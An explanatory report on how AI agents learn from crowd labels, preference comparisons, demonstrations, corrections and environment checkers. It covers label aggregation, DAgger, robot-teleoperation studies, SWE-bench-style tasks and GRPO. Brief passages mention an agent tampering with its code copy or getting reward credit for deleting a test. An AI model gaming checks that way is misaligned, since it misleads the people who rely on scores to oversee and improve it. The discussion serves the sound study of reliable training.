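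Missing knowledge has the same effect. A tax form with every box filled in looks complete to anyone who doesn't know that one box should be empty. Correct work can also look like failure, as when an agent rightly refuses to book a meeting that would end after 6pm. Metcalf and colleagues' crowd seems to have made such a shared error when it trained a "walk" that was really a run. Shared errors should be less common in most of the robot and driving tasks, though, because failures such as a robot falling over are easy to see.

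A developer can fix some of these cases cheaply by showing workers the formula in the cell or the contents of the drafts folder, but others need someone who knows the task.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

It helps to know which workers are more reliable. Suppose one worker is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. If the first says an attempt passed and the other two say it failed, a majority vote marks it as failed. But if passes and failures were equally likely to begin with, the odds are 4 to 1 that the attempt passed, because the first label multiplies the odds of a pass by 9 and each of the others multiplies them by 2/3.

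In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating such accuracies when nobody knows the true answers. Ibrahim and colleagues describe it as giving each worker a confusion matrix, a table of how often the worker gives each label for each true answer. This table is more informative than a single accuracy figure. For example, a lenient worker might pass 95% of good bookings and 60% of bad ones. A pass from this worker is weak evidence that a booking is good, but the worker is eight times as likely to fail a bad booking as a good one (40% against 5%).

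The method alternates between two steps. It first uses the current confusion matrices to estimate the probability q that item n has true answer k:

$$q_n(k) \propto d(k) \prod_m A_m(\ell_{nm}, k)$$

d(k) is the overall share of items with answer k, ℓ is the label that worker m gave to item n, and A is the entry in that worker's matrix. The method then treats these probabilities as provisional answers and counts how often each worker gave label j when the answer was k:

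$$A_m(j,k) = \frac{\sum_n q_n(k)\,\mathbb{I}[\ell_{nm}=j]}{\sum_n q_n(k)}$$

The sums run over the items that the worker labelled. The estimated shares d(k) are updated in the same way, and the two steps repeat until the numbers settle. The majority vote is a natural starting point. Workers who often agree with it gain influence, which changes some of the provisional answers and, in turn, the workers' estimated accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that the procedure can settle on a solution other than the best one, so the starting point matters.

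The method also assumes that workers' labels are independent once the true answer is fixed. Shared errors break that assumption and can make the method underrate an expert. Suppose an expert who is always right joins the crowd from the table. If the crowd is large, its majority is right on the easy items and wrong on the misleading ones, so the expert agrees with the majority on 80% of items. An ordinary worker agrees with it on 82.5% of the easy items and 80% of the misleading ones, or 82% overall. Starting from the majority vote, the method would therefore rate the expert slightly below the ordinary workers.

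Some later models add a term for the difficulty of each item, but you still can't tell from the labels alone whether a large majority is right or has been fooled. You can tell by adding questions with known answers, like those *Uni-RLHF* used to filter out careless workers, as long as some of them are misleading.

### Crowd-PrefRL

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) trains agents using crowd labels, and estimates each worker's reliability from how often workers agree. It uses the Spectral Meta-Learner, which is related to Dawid and Skene's method and also assumes that workers make errors independently. Under that assumption, more accurate workers agree with each other more often. If two options are equally likely to be right, workers who are right 90% and 80% of the time agree on 74% of items, while two who are right 60% of the time agree on only 52%. The Spectral Meta-Learner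 uses the agreement rates between all pairs of workers to weight each worker's vote. The winning labels then train the reward model in the usual loop.

The crowd was entirely simulated. Each simulated user had a random β between 0.1 and 10 and up to a 20% chance of an accidental slip, and some also gave more weight to the end of a clip. Most error rates were between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study had found in people.

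In a simulated walking task, the researchers drew 100 crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 users. Weighted votes were more accurate than majority votes in about 90% of the crowds, mostly by less than four percentage points. The advantage grew as the users differed more in skill, as expected, since weighting doesn't help when everyone is equally good. The weighted vote also beat the best single user in nearly all crowds.

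Chhan and colleagues argue that small gains add up because they recur in every round of training. To test this, they trained agents on labels from two crowds of 15. They chose the first crowd because weighting its votes improved accuracy by about four points. Agents trained on those weighted votes did better in all three robot tasks, and in two tasks they came close to agents trained on perfect labels. In the second crowd, weighting made little difference to either label accuracy or the agents' performance. The first crowd was at the favourable end of the usual range, so the typical benefit is probably smaller. Every user also had to label every pair, which means paying for 15 labels per pair.

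These experiments barely test for shared errors, because the simulated users differed mainly in how much random noise they added. In a more relevant test, eleven users wanted a hopping robot to move forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the weights separated the two groups without anyone having identified them. Later, the robot could do both well, so the groups gave the same labels and the weights no longer separated them. A few experts who recognize a bad attempt that others miss might show up as a minority in the same way. But the method assumes that most users share the right goal, so someone would have to examine the disagreement to discover that the minority was correct.

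### Checking labellers against the environment

An agent that also receives a reward from its environment can assess labellers without relying on whether they agree with each other. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) simulated eight trainers who called individual actions right or wrong in a small version of Pac-Man. The trainers' reliability ranged from 20% to 90%. The agent estimated each trainer's reliability by comparing the feedback with what it had learned from the game's score, and all eight estimates converged to the true values.

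A reliably wrong trainer is useful. If a trainer is right with probability C, each "right" label beyond the number of "wrong" ones multiplies the odds of an action by C/(1 − C). This factor is 4 for a trainer who is right 80% of the time and 1/4 for one who is right 20% of the time, so the agent can reverse the second trainer's feedback. Only trainers near 50% contribute nothing. When Yamagata and colleagues assumed that every trainer was right 80% of the time, the agent performed much worse if that assumption was wrong.

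*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) added a way for the agent to choose what to ask about. After each episode, the agent requests feedback on the actions it is least sure about. With four actions available, it is least sure about an action when it gives that action a 25% chance of being the best. The four simulated trainers were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. One task was to control blood glucose in simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, and the figures below show the percentage of time spent in the healthy range during training.

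| Simulated patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

Most of the gain came from having feedback at all, and choosing which questions to ask added another five to eight points. Choosing the questions helped most on grid-game maps where the agent had to pass through particular squares, and made almost no difference in Taxi, a game with many good routes. All the agents learned from lookup tables, which don't scale to large problems. The trainers were simulated and found the uncertain cases no harder than average, but real trainers may find them harder. The check against the environment is only as reliable as the environment's reward. If the reward gives credit for a deleted test, the check won't identify workers who approved the deletion.

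### Asking the right expert

So far each labeller has had one level of reliability, but people know some subjects better than others. The developer therefore has to decide which labeller to ask about which comparison, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman call the expertise problem. In their model, β depends on both the labeller and the pair of attempts being compared.

For example, an office agent that handles both contracts and expense claims might learn from a lawyer and an accountant. Suppose that each has β = 2 in their own field and 0.2 in the other's. For a gap of one point, each is right 88% of the time in their own field and 55% in the other's. If the software assigns comparisons to the two at random, the labels are 72% accurate, about the same as the crowd above. Sending each comparison to the expert in its field would make them 88% accurate.

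Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the effect with four simulated teachers, each reliable in a different region of the task, averaging five runs.

| How teachers and comparisons were chosen | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher | 396 | 259 |
| Best teacher for each pair | 756 | 890 |
| Best teacher, similar attempts only | 580 | 950 |
| Best teacher, mix of similar and informative pairs | 794 | 939 |

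Picking the best teacher more than tripled the walking score. The pole result is less certain, because the standard deviations in the first two rows were both above 330. The last two rows cover pairs that combine different specialisms. Nobody is well placed to judge whether a flawed contract is better than a flawed expense claim, so the software can favour pairs from the same field. In the pole task, choosing only similar attempts lowered the score, perhaps because such pairs often provide little information.

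The software in these experiments was given each teacher's expertise, which a developer wouldn't know. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023) addresses this problem for one-off decisions based on expert advice. Its method divides situations into groups and uses the results of past decisions to learn whose advice to follow in each group. An agent's results take longer to arrive and depend on many steps, so the same approach would probably need much more data for agents.

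### What people judge when they compare

Workers can also depart from the formula together without making a mistake. Bradley-Terry training assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible play. When each action has a predictable result,

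$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

V* is the total reward that the best policy would collect from a given state onward.

Suppose a delivery van loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin it picks up and gains 50 for reaching its destination, five moves away. Its best possible score is 45. In one clip, it makes two moves away from the destination and picks up a coin each time. In a second clip, it makes two moves towards the destination and finds no coins.

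| | Away, with coins | Towards, without coins |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | 0 | −2 |
| Best reward still available | 43 | 47 |
| Regret | 2 | 0 |

With β = 1, a person who adds up the rewards should prefer the coins 88% of the time, while a person who judges the decisions should prefer the other clip just as often. If a reward model assumes that people add up rewards when they actually judge decisions, collecting more votes would only reinforce the error. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes this mistake, in which the model learns how each move compares with the best one and training treats that as the reward.

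To see which account fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught the delivery game to workers on Mechanical Turk and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The average penalty for predicting their choices was 0.57 with regret and 0.62 with summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret fits better, but neither fits well, since these penalties correspond to giving the worker's actual choice a typical probability of only 57% and 54%. With about 18 to 90 preferences, reward models based on regret led to near-optimal driving more often than those based on summed reward. With several hundred, both kinds led to near-optimal driving.

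Developers can influence which judgement they get. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) found that people's choices moved towards a given account when the screen showed the number that account relies on, or when people had practised calculating it. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings. However, closer conformity didn't always produce a better agent. People trained to add up rewards did so more consistently, but the reward models learned from their labels performed comparatively poorly.

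Training people to judge decisions also did not carry over to a second game, although training them to add up rewards did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the method and then a new game tired people out. Judging a decision also requires some idea of the best one, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people are less likely to have that outside their expertise.

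## Whose demonstrations and corrections should an agent learn from?

A person can show an agent what to do instead of judging its attempts. A demonstration supplies an action for every step, but the demonstrator has to be able to do the task. People can also correct an agent while it works, which requires them to notice when something is about to go wrong. The studies below mostly involve robots that people control remotely, so they are better evidence about dexterity than about office knowledge.

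### Why imitation gets harder on long tasks

In imitation learning, software records what the demonstrator saw and did at each step. Training then adjusts the policy to give the recorded actions a higher probability. Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboCrowd*, a study of robot demonstrations by members of the public, write the quantity to be minimised as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\right]$$

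D is the set of recorded pairs of observation o and action a, and θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers. Suppose the manager's assistant saw five events in the calendar and searched again from 11:00. If the policy assigns the second search a probability of 50%, the penalty is 0.69. Raising the probability to 90% cuts the penalty to 0.11. This training doesn't require anyone to define a reward or judge an attempt.

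Small errors add up over a long task. A policy that picks the right action 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A mistake matters less if the agent can recover from it, but good demonstrators rarely make mistakes, so their recordings seldom show how to recover.

In the worst case, the policy does everything wrong after its first mistake, because no demonstration covered the situation it is in. With a 1% chance of that mistake at each step, a task of 10 steps would contain about 0.5 wrong steps on average, and a task of 100 steps would contain about 37, or about seventy times as many. A policy that recovered immediately from each mistake would average one wrong step in 100.

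Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general limit. Let J be the expected total cost of a task with T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. If the policy π̂ differs from the expert π* with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, then

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows an extra cost of 100, which is as bad as the task can go. The bound improves if ε is the error rate in the states that the policy itself visits:

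$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can correct the mistake within a step, u is about 1, and the extra cost in the example falls from 100 to 1. But even an expert can't undo some mistakes, such as emailing a confidential file to the wrong person. In those cases u may be close to T, which would make the second bound little better than the first.

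### DAgger: labelling the agent's own mistakes

To get the better bound, the policy has to learn from the situations it gets itself into. Ross and colleagues' method for this is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert demonstrates the task, and a policy trains on the recordings. The policy then attempts the task, and the expert says what they would have done in each state it reached. The developer adds those answers to the original recordings, trains a new policy on all the data, and repeats the cycle. At the end, the developer keeps the policy that did best in validation.

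Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game in which a badly steered kart falls off the track. A human expert supplied the steering. Training on more of the expert's own laps didn't improve the policy, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of about 1,000 labelled images each, and never after fifteen.

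The same thing happened in a version of Super Mario Bros. The expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so this test is not evidence about people. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed Mario right up against one. A policy trained only on those demonstrations would get stuck there. DAgger policies also reached such positions in early rounds, but the program labeled them with the actions it would take, and later policies learned to get free.

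DAgger requires an expert who can give the right action in situations they would normally avoid, and do so while the agent is in control. It also takes a lot of the expert's time, since every round produces new states to label.

Later theory suggests that plain imitation is less fragile than the T² bound implies, at least for some agents. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) considers policies trained with the logarithmic penalty above on demonstrations from an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. With probability at least 1 − δ, such a policy satisfies

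$$D^2_{\mathrm{H}}\left(\mathbb{P}^{\hat{\pi}}, \mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\right) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side measures how much the policy's whole trajectories differ from the expert's, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Task length doesn't appear. This is compatible with Ross and colleagues' bound, because a 100-step demonstration contains ten times as many recorded actions as a 10-step one, so the error rate ε, which their bound treats as given, can be lower on long tasks.

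The same guarantee doesn't extend to robots whose actions are continuous, such as a steering angle or the speed of a joint. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors in this setting can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when both the expert and the policy are simple. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that changing the learning procedure alone can't avoid this. It proposes having the policy commit to several actions at a time and collecting demonstrations that explore beyond the expert's usual path. An office agent picks from a list of tools and writes text, so its actions are discrete and its errors should compound less severely. But the guarantee assumes that the expert is perfectly consistent, and a group of people never is.

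### How much the demonstrator's skill matters

The most detailed comparison of demonstrators is *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), in which people controlled simulated robot arms remotely. One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task. Six others recorded 50 each, and the researchers grouped them by experience into two "better", two "okay" and two "worse" operators.

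One task was to pick up a square nut and fit it onto a rod, which takes precision. The table shows how often the trained policies succeeded, averaged over three runs. One kind of policy acted only on its current observation, and the other also had a memory of earlier ones.

| Demonstrations | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from worse operators | 22% | 39% |
| 100 from okay operators | 27% | 45% |
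| 100 from better operators | 59% | 66% |
| 100 better and 100 worse | 47% | 73% |
| 100 better and 100 okay | 57% | 74% |
| 200 from one experienced operator | 79% | 84% |

With the same amount of data, policies trained on better operators' demonstrations performed much better. The gap was smaller on an easier task, moving a drink can from one bin to another. There, policies with memory succeeded 92% of the time when trained on the worse operators' demonstrations and 99% of the time when trained on the better operators'.

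Adding 100 demonstrations from the worse operators to good ones raised the success rate of the policy with memory from 66% to 73%, but lowered that of the simpler policy from 59% to 47%. The worse operators' demonstrations helped the policy with memory almost as much as the okay operators' did. All these figures are somewhat inflated, because Mandlekar and colleagues reported each policy's best result from any point in training.

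Software with data on which actions led to success might be able to pick out the good parts of a mixed collection of demonstrations. Mandlekar and colleagues tried algorithms designed to do this, using methods available in 2021, and most did worse than imitation. In one test, a single operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions, throwing the can out of the bin in the failures. Imitation with memory reached 70% success on this data, while two standard reward-based algorithms reached 45% and 6%.

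### Skilled people with different habits

Demonstrations from several people can be hard to imitate together, even when each person is a good demonstrator. If one driver steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, a policy that learns the average of their actions will drive straight into it.

Mandlekar and colleagues found signs of this. Their policies normally learned a distribution with several peaks, which can represent "left or right" without averaging the two. When the policies instead predicted a single action, performance on the six operators' data dropped considerably, by 58% of its previous level in one two-armed task. They attribute the generally weaker results from the six operators' data to both clumsiness and variety in the demonstrations, but their design can't separate these causes, because the single experienced operator was more skilled than most of the six and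 also had only one style.

To isolate the effect of style, a study would have to compare one expert with several equally good experts, using the same number of demonstrations. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) comes closer by looking at variety among experts. It found that experts perform the same movements at different speeds, which makes the policy harder to learn, and that correcting for speed improved results substantially. Unnecessary pauses in the recordings also hurt performance. The speed correction doesn't work for tasks like table tennis, where speed is part of the skill.

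Demonstrations can vary in situation without varying in method. *One-Shot Real-World Demonstration Synthesis for Scalable Bimanual Manipulation* (2025) generates many robot demonstrations from a single real one by varying the environment. It deliberately keeps the order of the steps fixed, and shuffling them showed no benefit in preliminary tests. This is a reason for developers to collect demonstrations from a few people in many different situations, and to agree with them beforehand on how to do the task.

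According to *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), novices produce fewer demonstrations than experts and are less consistent from one trial to the next. An expert's recordings may therefore be easier to imitate partly because the expert repeats the same movement, whether or not it is the best one.

### Demonstrations from the public

Mirchandani and colleagues put a two-armed robot in a university café for two weeks and let anyone with a university card use it. After a tutorial of under a minute, people moved a pair of lightweight arms and the robot's arms copied them. The tasks mostly involved getting sweets out of a bin, a dispenser or a sealed bag, and people could keep what they got. In all, 231 people recorded 817 episodes.

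People spent 36% of their time playing freely and 10% on the tutorial, so a good part of that time didn't produce usable demonstrations. They also followed their own preferences, spending twice as long on the sweets that people generally preferred, and about four times as long opening the sealed bag as taking the same sweet from an open bin. People who looked at the leaderboard recorded more and better demonstrations, but this may be because keener people were more likely to look.

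The researchers then trained policies with and without the public's recordings. "Mixed" means training on both public and expert demonstrations, and "mixed, then expert" means doing that and then training further on the expert ones alone. The first four rows show success rates in 40 trials, and the last two show a score out of 100 for partial progress on longer tasks.

| Task | Expert demonstrations | Expert only | Mixed | Mixed, then expert |
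|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Chew | 30 | 37.5 | 27.5 | 42.5 |
| Tootsie Roll | 30 | 42.5 | 25 | 40 |
| Hershey's Kiss | 60 | 20 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Hi-Chew (bag scene) | 80 | 20 | 12.5 | 40 |
| Jelly bean dispenser | 100 | 48.9 | 8.9 | 19.7 |
| Sealed bag | 100 | 5.4 | 17.1 | 22.1 |

Training on a mix of expert and public data made four of the six policies worse than training on expert data alone. Finishing the training with expert data gave better results than expert data alone on four tasks, but some of the differences are tiny. On the first Hi-Chew task, the success rates were 42.5% and 37.5%, or 17 and 15 successes in 40 trials. The jelly bean policy did far worse when the public's recordings were included, and Mirchandani and colleagues note that those recordings were especially diverse.

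The public's recordings of the sealed bag also helped with a new task, opening a bag of tools. A policy trained first on those recordings and then on 50 expert demonstrations slid the bag open 80% of the time, compared with 60% for a policy trained only on the expert demonstrations.

These comparisons don't show whether amateurs can replace experts, because the researchers trained every policy on the full set of expert demonstrations and used the public's recordings only as extra data. They also didn't test whether a few more expert demonstrations would have helped just as much.

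Better equipment can make up for some lack of skill, but the 2026 study of novices shows that the number of successful recordings is a poor measure of how much it helps. The novices controlled a robot hand, which a screen displayed in one of three ways. Those who saw it with the thumb and index finger emphasised completed 441 of 600 trials, while those who saw the hand's real shape completed 320. Yet the 441 recordings produced the weakest policy of the three groups (46.3% success) when the policy observed the scene as a cloud of points in space. The same recordings produced the strongest policy (57.3%) when it observed markers on the hand's fingertips and joints, like those the novices had seen.

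A likely reason is that people act on what they can see, and a policy can't learn to react to something missing from its observations. Expert demonstrations can have this problem too. If the manager's assistant moves a meeting because she remembers that it is never urgent, the recording shows the move without the reason, and the agent may learn to move meetings that matter.

### Taking over when the agent goes wrong

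DAgger requires the expert to label every state, which is awkward on a real robot. In HG-DAgger, a "human-gated" variant, a person watches the policy work and takes the controls when it does badly. The policy then learns to imitate what the person did. This collects data on the agent's own mistakes without asking the expert to label the many steps that went fine.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combines such corrections with reinforcement learning in a system called HIL-SERL. A person first records 20 to 30 demonstrations. They also record examples of success and failure, which are used to train a program to recognise from camera images whether the task is complete. The robot then practises and receives a reward when the program detects success. The person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when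 the robot gets stuck or is about to reach a state it can't recover from.

Each round of training draws equally from two stores of data, one holding the robot's practice and the other holding the demonstrations. The person's actions during a correction go into both stores, while the robot's own actions go only into the practice store. Corrections therefore make up a larger share of the training data than of the robot's time. The policy doesn't have to copy them, though, because the reward also affects which actions it learns to prefer.

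Luo and colleagues tested this on twelve tasks, such as inserting a memory card into a computer and fitting a timing belt. Training took between one and two and a half hours for most tasks, and the policies succeeded in all 100 test trials on every task. Policies trained by imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds for Luo's policies. For ten of the tasks, imitation used HG-DAgger with the same number of practice episodes and a comparable amount of correction, so the improvement came from adding a reward to roughly the same human effort.

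The corrections were still essential for some tasks. Without them, even with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 or so, the robot succeeded 48% of the time with the memory card and never assembled a car dashboard. It did learn to flip an object in a pan 100% of the time, so not every task needs human corrections.

The policy improved faster when people made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. Luo and colleagues warn against long interventions that repeatedly carry the robot through to success, because the software then overestimates how well the robot was doing before the person stepped in. Interventions can also inflate the success rate during training, since an attempt that a person rescued still counts as a success.

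### When every correction counts as good

The company Physical Intelligence uses corrections differently in a much larger model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. The robot then attempted tasks such as folding laundry, and people marked each attempt as a success or failure. An expert operator watched some attempts and stepped in to correct mistakes.

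From these records, a second model learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is finished. The training uses its predictions to judge each action by its advantage:

$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

The reward r is −1 for each step, and V is minus the predicted number of steps remaining. Suppose the prediction is 100 steps now and, 50 steps later, 30. The advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the second prediction were 70, the advantage would be −20.

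The policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, each with a text label indicating whether its advantage was above a threshold. When the robot is deployed, the software gives the policy the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that went with good progress. Unlike the 2021 algorithms, which performed poorly on mixed recordings, this method lets the policy learn from poor actions as examples of poor actions.

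The software skips this assessment for corrections and labels them all positive, whatever their advantage. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but also report that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality, because taking over mid-movement is disruptive. A novice's fumbled correction would get the same label. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts the method to humanoid robots in shops, keeps this rule.

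Training on the robot's own attempts and the corrections more than doubled the number of tasks it completed per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate. The robot also assembled cardboard boxes twice as fast after two rounds, each with 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections. These results don't show how much the corrections contributed, because the training also used the robot's own attempts and success labels.

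In other tests, the robot improved a lot through practice without any corrections. After two rounds of 300 attempts, it folded T-shirts and shorts 50% faster, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time after just the first round. In a stricter test, a shirt counted as folded only if the collar faced up, and the robot started from a position that often led to failure. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues conclude that corrections are useful for large mistakes and for showing the robot things it wouldn't discover by itself, while practice is better for speed and fine detail. The robot in these tests already knew roughly how to fold, whereas the HIL-SERL robot trained without corrections had no similar knowledge of its dashboard task.

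Few studies compare people who give corrections. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different amounts of experience corrected a robot that was learning to hang up a mug. Each operator supervised three rounds of 25 attempts. The table shows the share of the robot's working time, counted from the start, that each operator spent in control.

| Operator | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|
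| A | 16.1% | 11.8% |
| B | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| C | 16.4% | 14.7% |

Operator B intervened most at first, but in the last two rounds was in control for roughly 13% of the time, close to A's 10% and C's 14%, assuming the rounds were about equally long. This is encouraging for using less experienced people, but with only one person at each level, the effects of experience and temperament can't be separated. The measure also depends on the operators' own decisions, because a person who becomes more tolerant of sloppy movements takes over less often even if the robot hasn't improved.

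### What this means for agents that use computers

Recording someone at a computer is easier than recording someone who controls a robot. The software logs each click or tool call along with what was on the screen, and the demonstrator needs no special equipment. Office workers already have the physical skill, so experts differ from novices mainly in their knowledge of the task.

That makes some of the robot findings more useful than others. Differences in speed, which caused problems for the robot policies, matter little when the software waits for each action, but differences in procedure still matter. If one assistant checks the calendar before looking up Dmitri's address and another does the reverse, an agent can learn either order, but it needs a record of what it has already done. Hidden knowledge is probably a bigger problem than for robots, since so many office decisions depend on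 things that aren't on the screen. Asking demonstrators to write down the reasons for their choices would record some of that knowledge.

A checker can reject recordings that end in the wrong state, which makes it safer to accept demonstrations from people with little experience. But it will miss recordings that reach the right state by a bad route, as it does with an agent's own attempts. In the robot studies, successful recordings varied widely in how well a policy could learn from them.

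DAgger suits office agents better than kart-racing agents because a developer can pause the software, show an expert the state the agent has reached and ask what to do next. The expert's time is best spent on states where the agent has made a mistake but can still recover, such as when an invitation addressed to the wrong person is still in the drafts folder. Once the agent has sent the invitation, the best available action may be to apologize, so it is more useful for the expert to label the step before sending.

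## What does the environment's own feedback provide, and where does it go wrong?

An agent that works on a computer gets feedback from the software whether or not anyone is watching. A command returns output, a broken program returns an error message, and a checker can score the result of a whole attempt. Developers can therefore run far more attempts than people could label, which is one reason some researchers want agents to learn mainly from experience. But the score still depends on human judgement, because people choose the tasks and decide what counts as success.

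### From a bug report to a score

Pylint, a program that finds mistakes in Python code, includes a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of how a program is organised. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable should hold. When a variable `a` had the hint `str`, for a string of text, the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String".

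That complaint is now a task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems for testing agents. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how these tasks work. The agent gets pylint's code from before the fix, with the text of the complaint as its instruction. It can usually run commands and edit files, so it sees error messages and the results of the project's existing tests as it works. When it finishes, a checker runs hidden tests on the changed code, and the attempt passes only if every test passes. Some of these tests fail on the original code and pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, so they catch changes that break something else.

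SWE-bench Verified is for measurement, but developers build training tasks from the same parts. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) introduced what it describes as the first public training environment to combine real bug reports with tests that run. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) used both kinds of test as a reward. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a language model, describes more than 10,000 such environments in nine programming languages, built by early 2026.

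The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes the process in detail. An agent takes a past change to a software project, goes back to the code before that change, works out which other software the project needs, and writes a setup and a checker. The checker must fail on the old code and pass with the real fix. Reflection removes the project's later history from the copy given to the agent being trained, since that history contains the answer. It runs the tests in a separate environment, so any tampering with that copy can't carry over into the grading. An agent that uses up its text allowance gets no reward for correctness.

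The calendar task has the same parts, but its checker reads a database. It can compare hashes, as Reflection does for some tasks that involve tools, instead of testing conditions one by one. A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the code. A checker that hashes the calendar would therefore fail an agent that booked the right meeting under a different title, unless the hash left out titles.

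| Part | Coding task | Calendar task | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Pylint before the fix | Calendar, mail and directory | What to load and what to remove |
| Instruction | The user's complaint | The manager's request | What to ask for, and in how much detail |
| Permitted actions | Commands and file edits | Calls to calendar and mail tools | Tools, time limits, internet access |
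| Final state | The changed code | The changed databases | Which parts the checker gets to see |
| Check | Hidden tests | Conditions or a hash | Which results count as correct |
| Score | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 | Whether to give partial credit |

The wording of an instruction can greatly affect how often agents succeed. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports results from Calendar Gym, a practice environment built by the company Turing. Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when tasks named calendars by their exact identifiers, and about 40% when the same tasks described them in ordinary language.

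In the pylint task, the score mostly reflects the judgement of whoever wrote the tests that went with the original fix. That person knows the software well but wasn't trying to write tests for grading other people's solutions. Reflection relies less on individual programmers because language models write many of its checkers and review them, but its staff still had to decide what the reviewing models should accept.

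### Comparing attempts at the same task

A score of 1 doesn't show how much the agent should learn from the attempt, since the task may have been easy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, deals with this by having the policy attempt each task several times and comparing the scores. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, write the advantage of attempt i as

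$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G) + \epsilon}$$

Here r is the score, G is the number of attempts in the group, std is the standard deviation of their scores, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the agent attempts the pylint task eight times and passes twice. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.433 if calculated over the whole group, as in *Dr. MAS* (2026), a paper on training several agents together. Each pass has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58. Training makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

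| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The group's average indicates how difficult a task is, so nobody has to rate the tasks by hand. A success on a task the agent rarely completes counts for a lot, and so does a failure on one it nearly always gets right.

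If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the attempts use computing time without teaching the agent anything. This happens often on hard tasks. An agent with a 10% chance of success will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, and one with a 1% chance will do so 92% of the time. Reflection therefore removed tasks that its model almost always failed or almost always solved. Which tasks are useful also changes as the agent improves. Reflection's model could reliably solve about 10% of the competitive programming problems at the start of training and about 70% by the end, so many tasks that had been useful became too easy to teach it anything.

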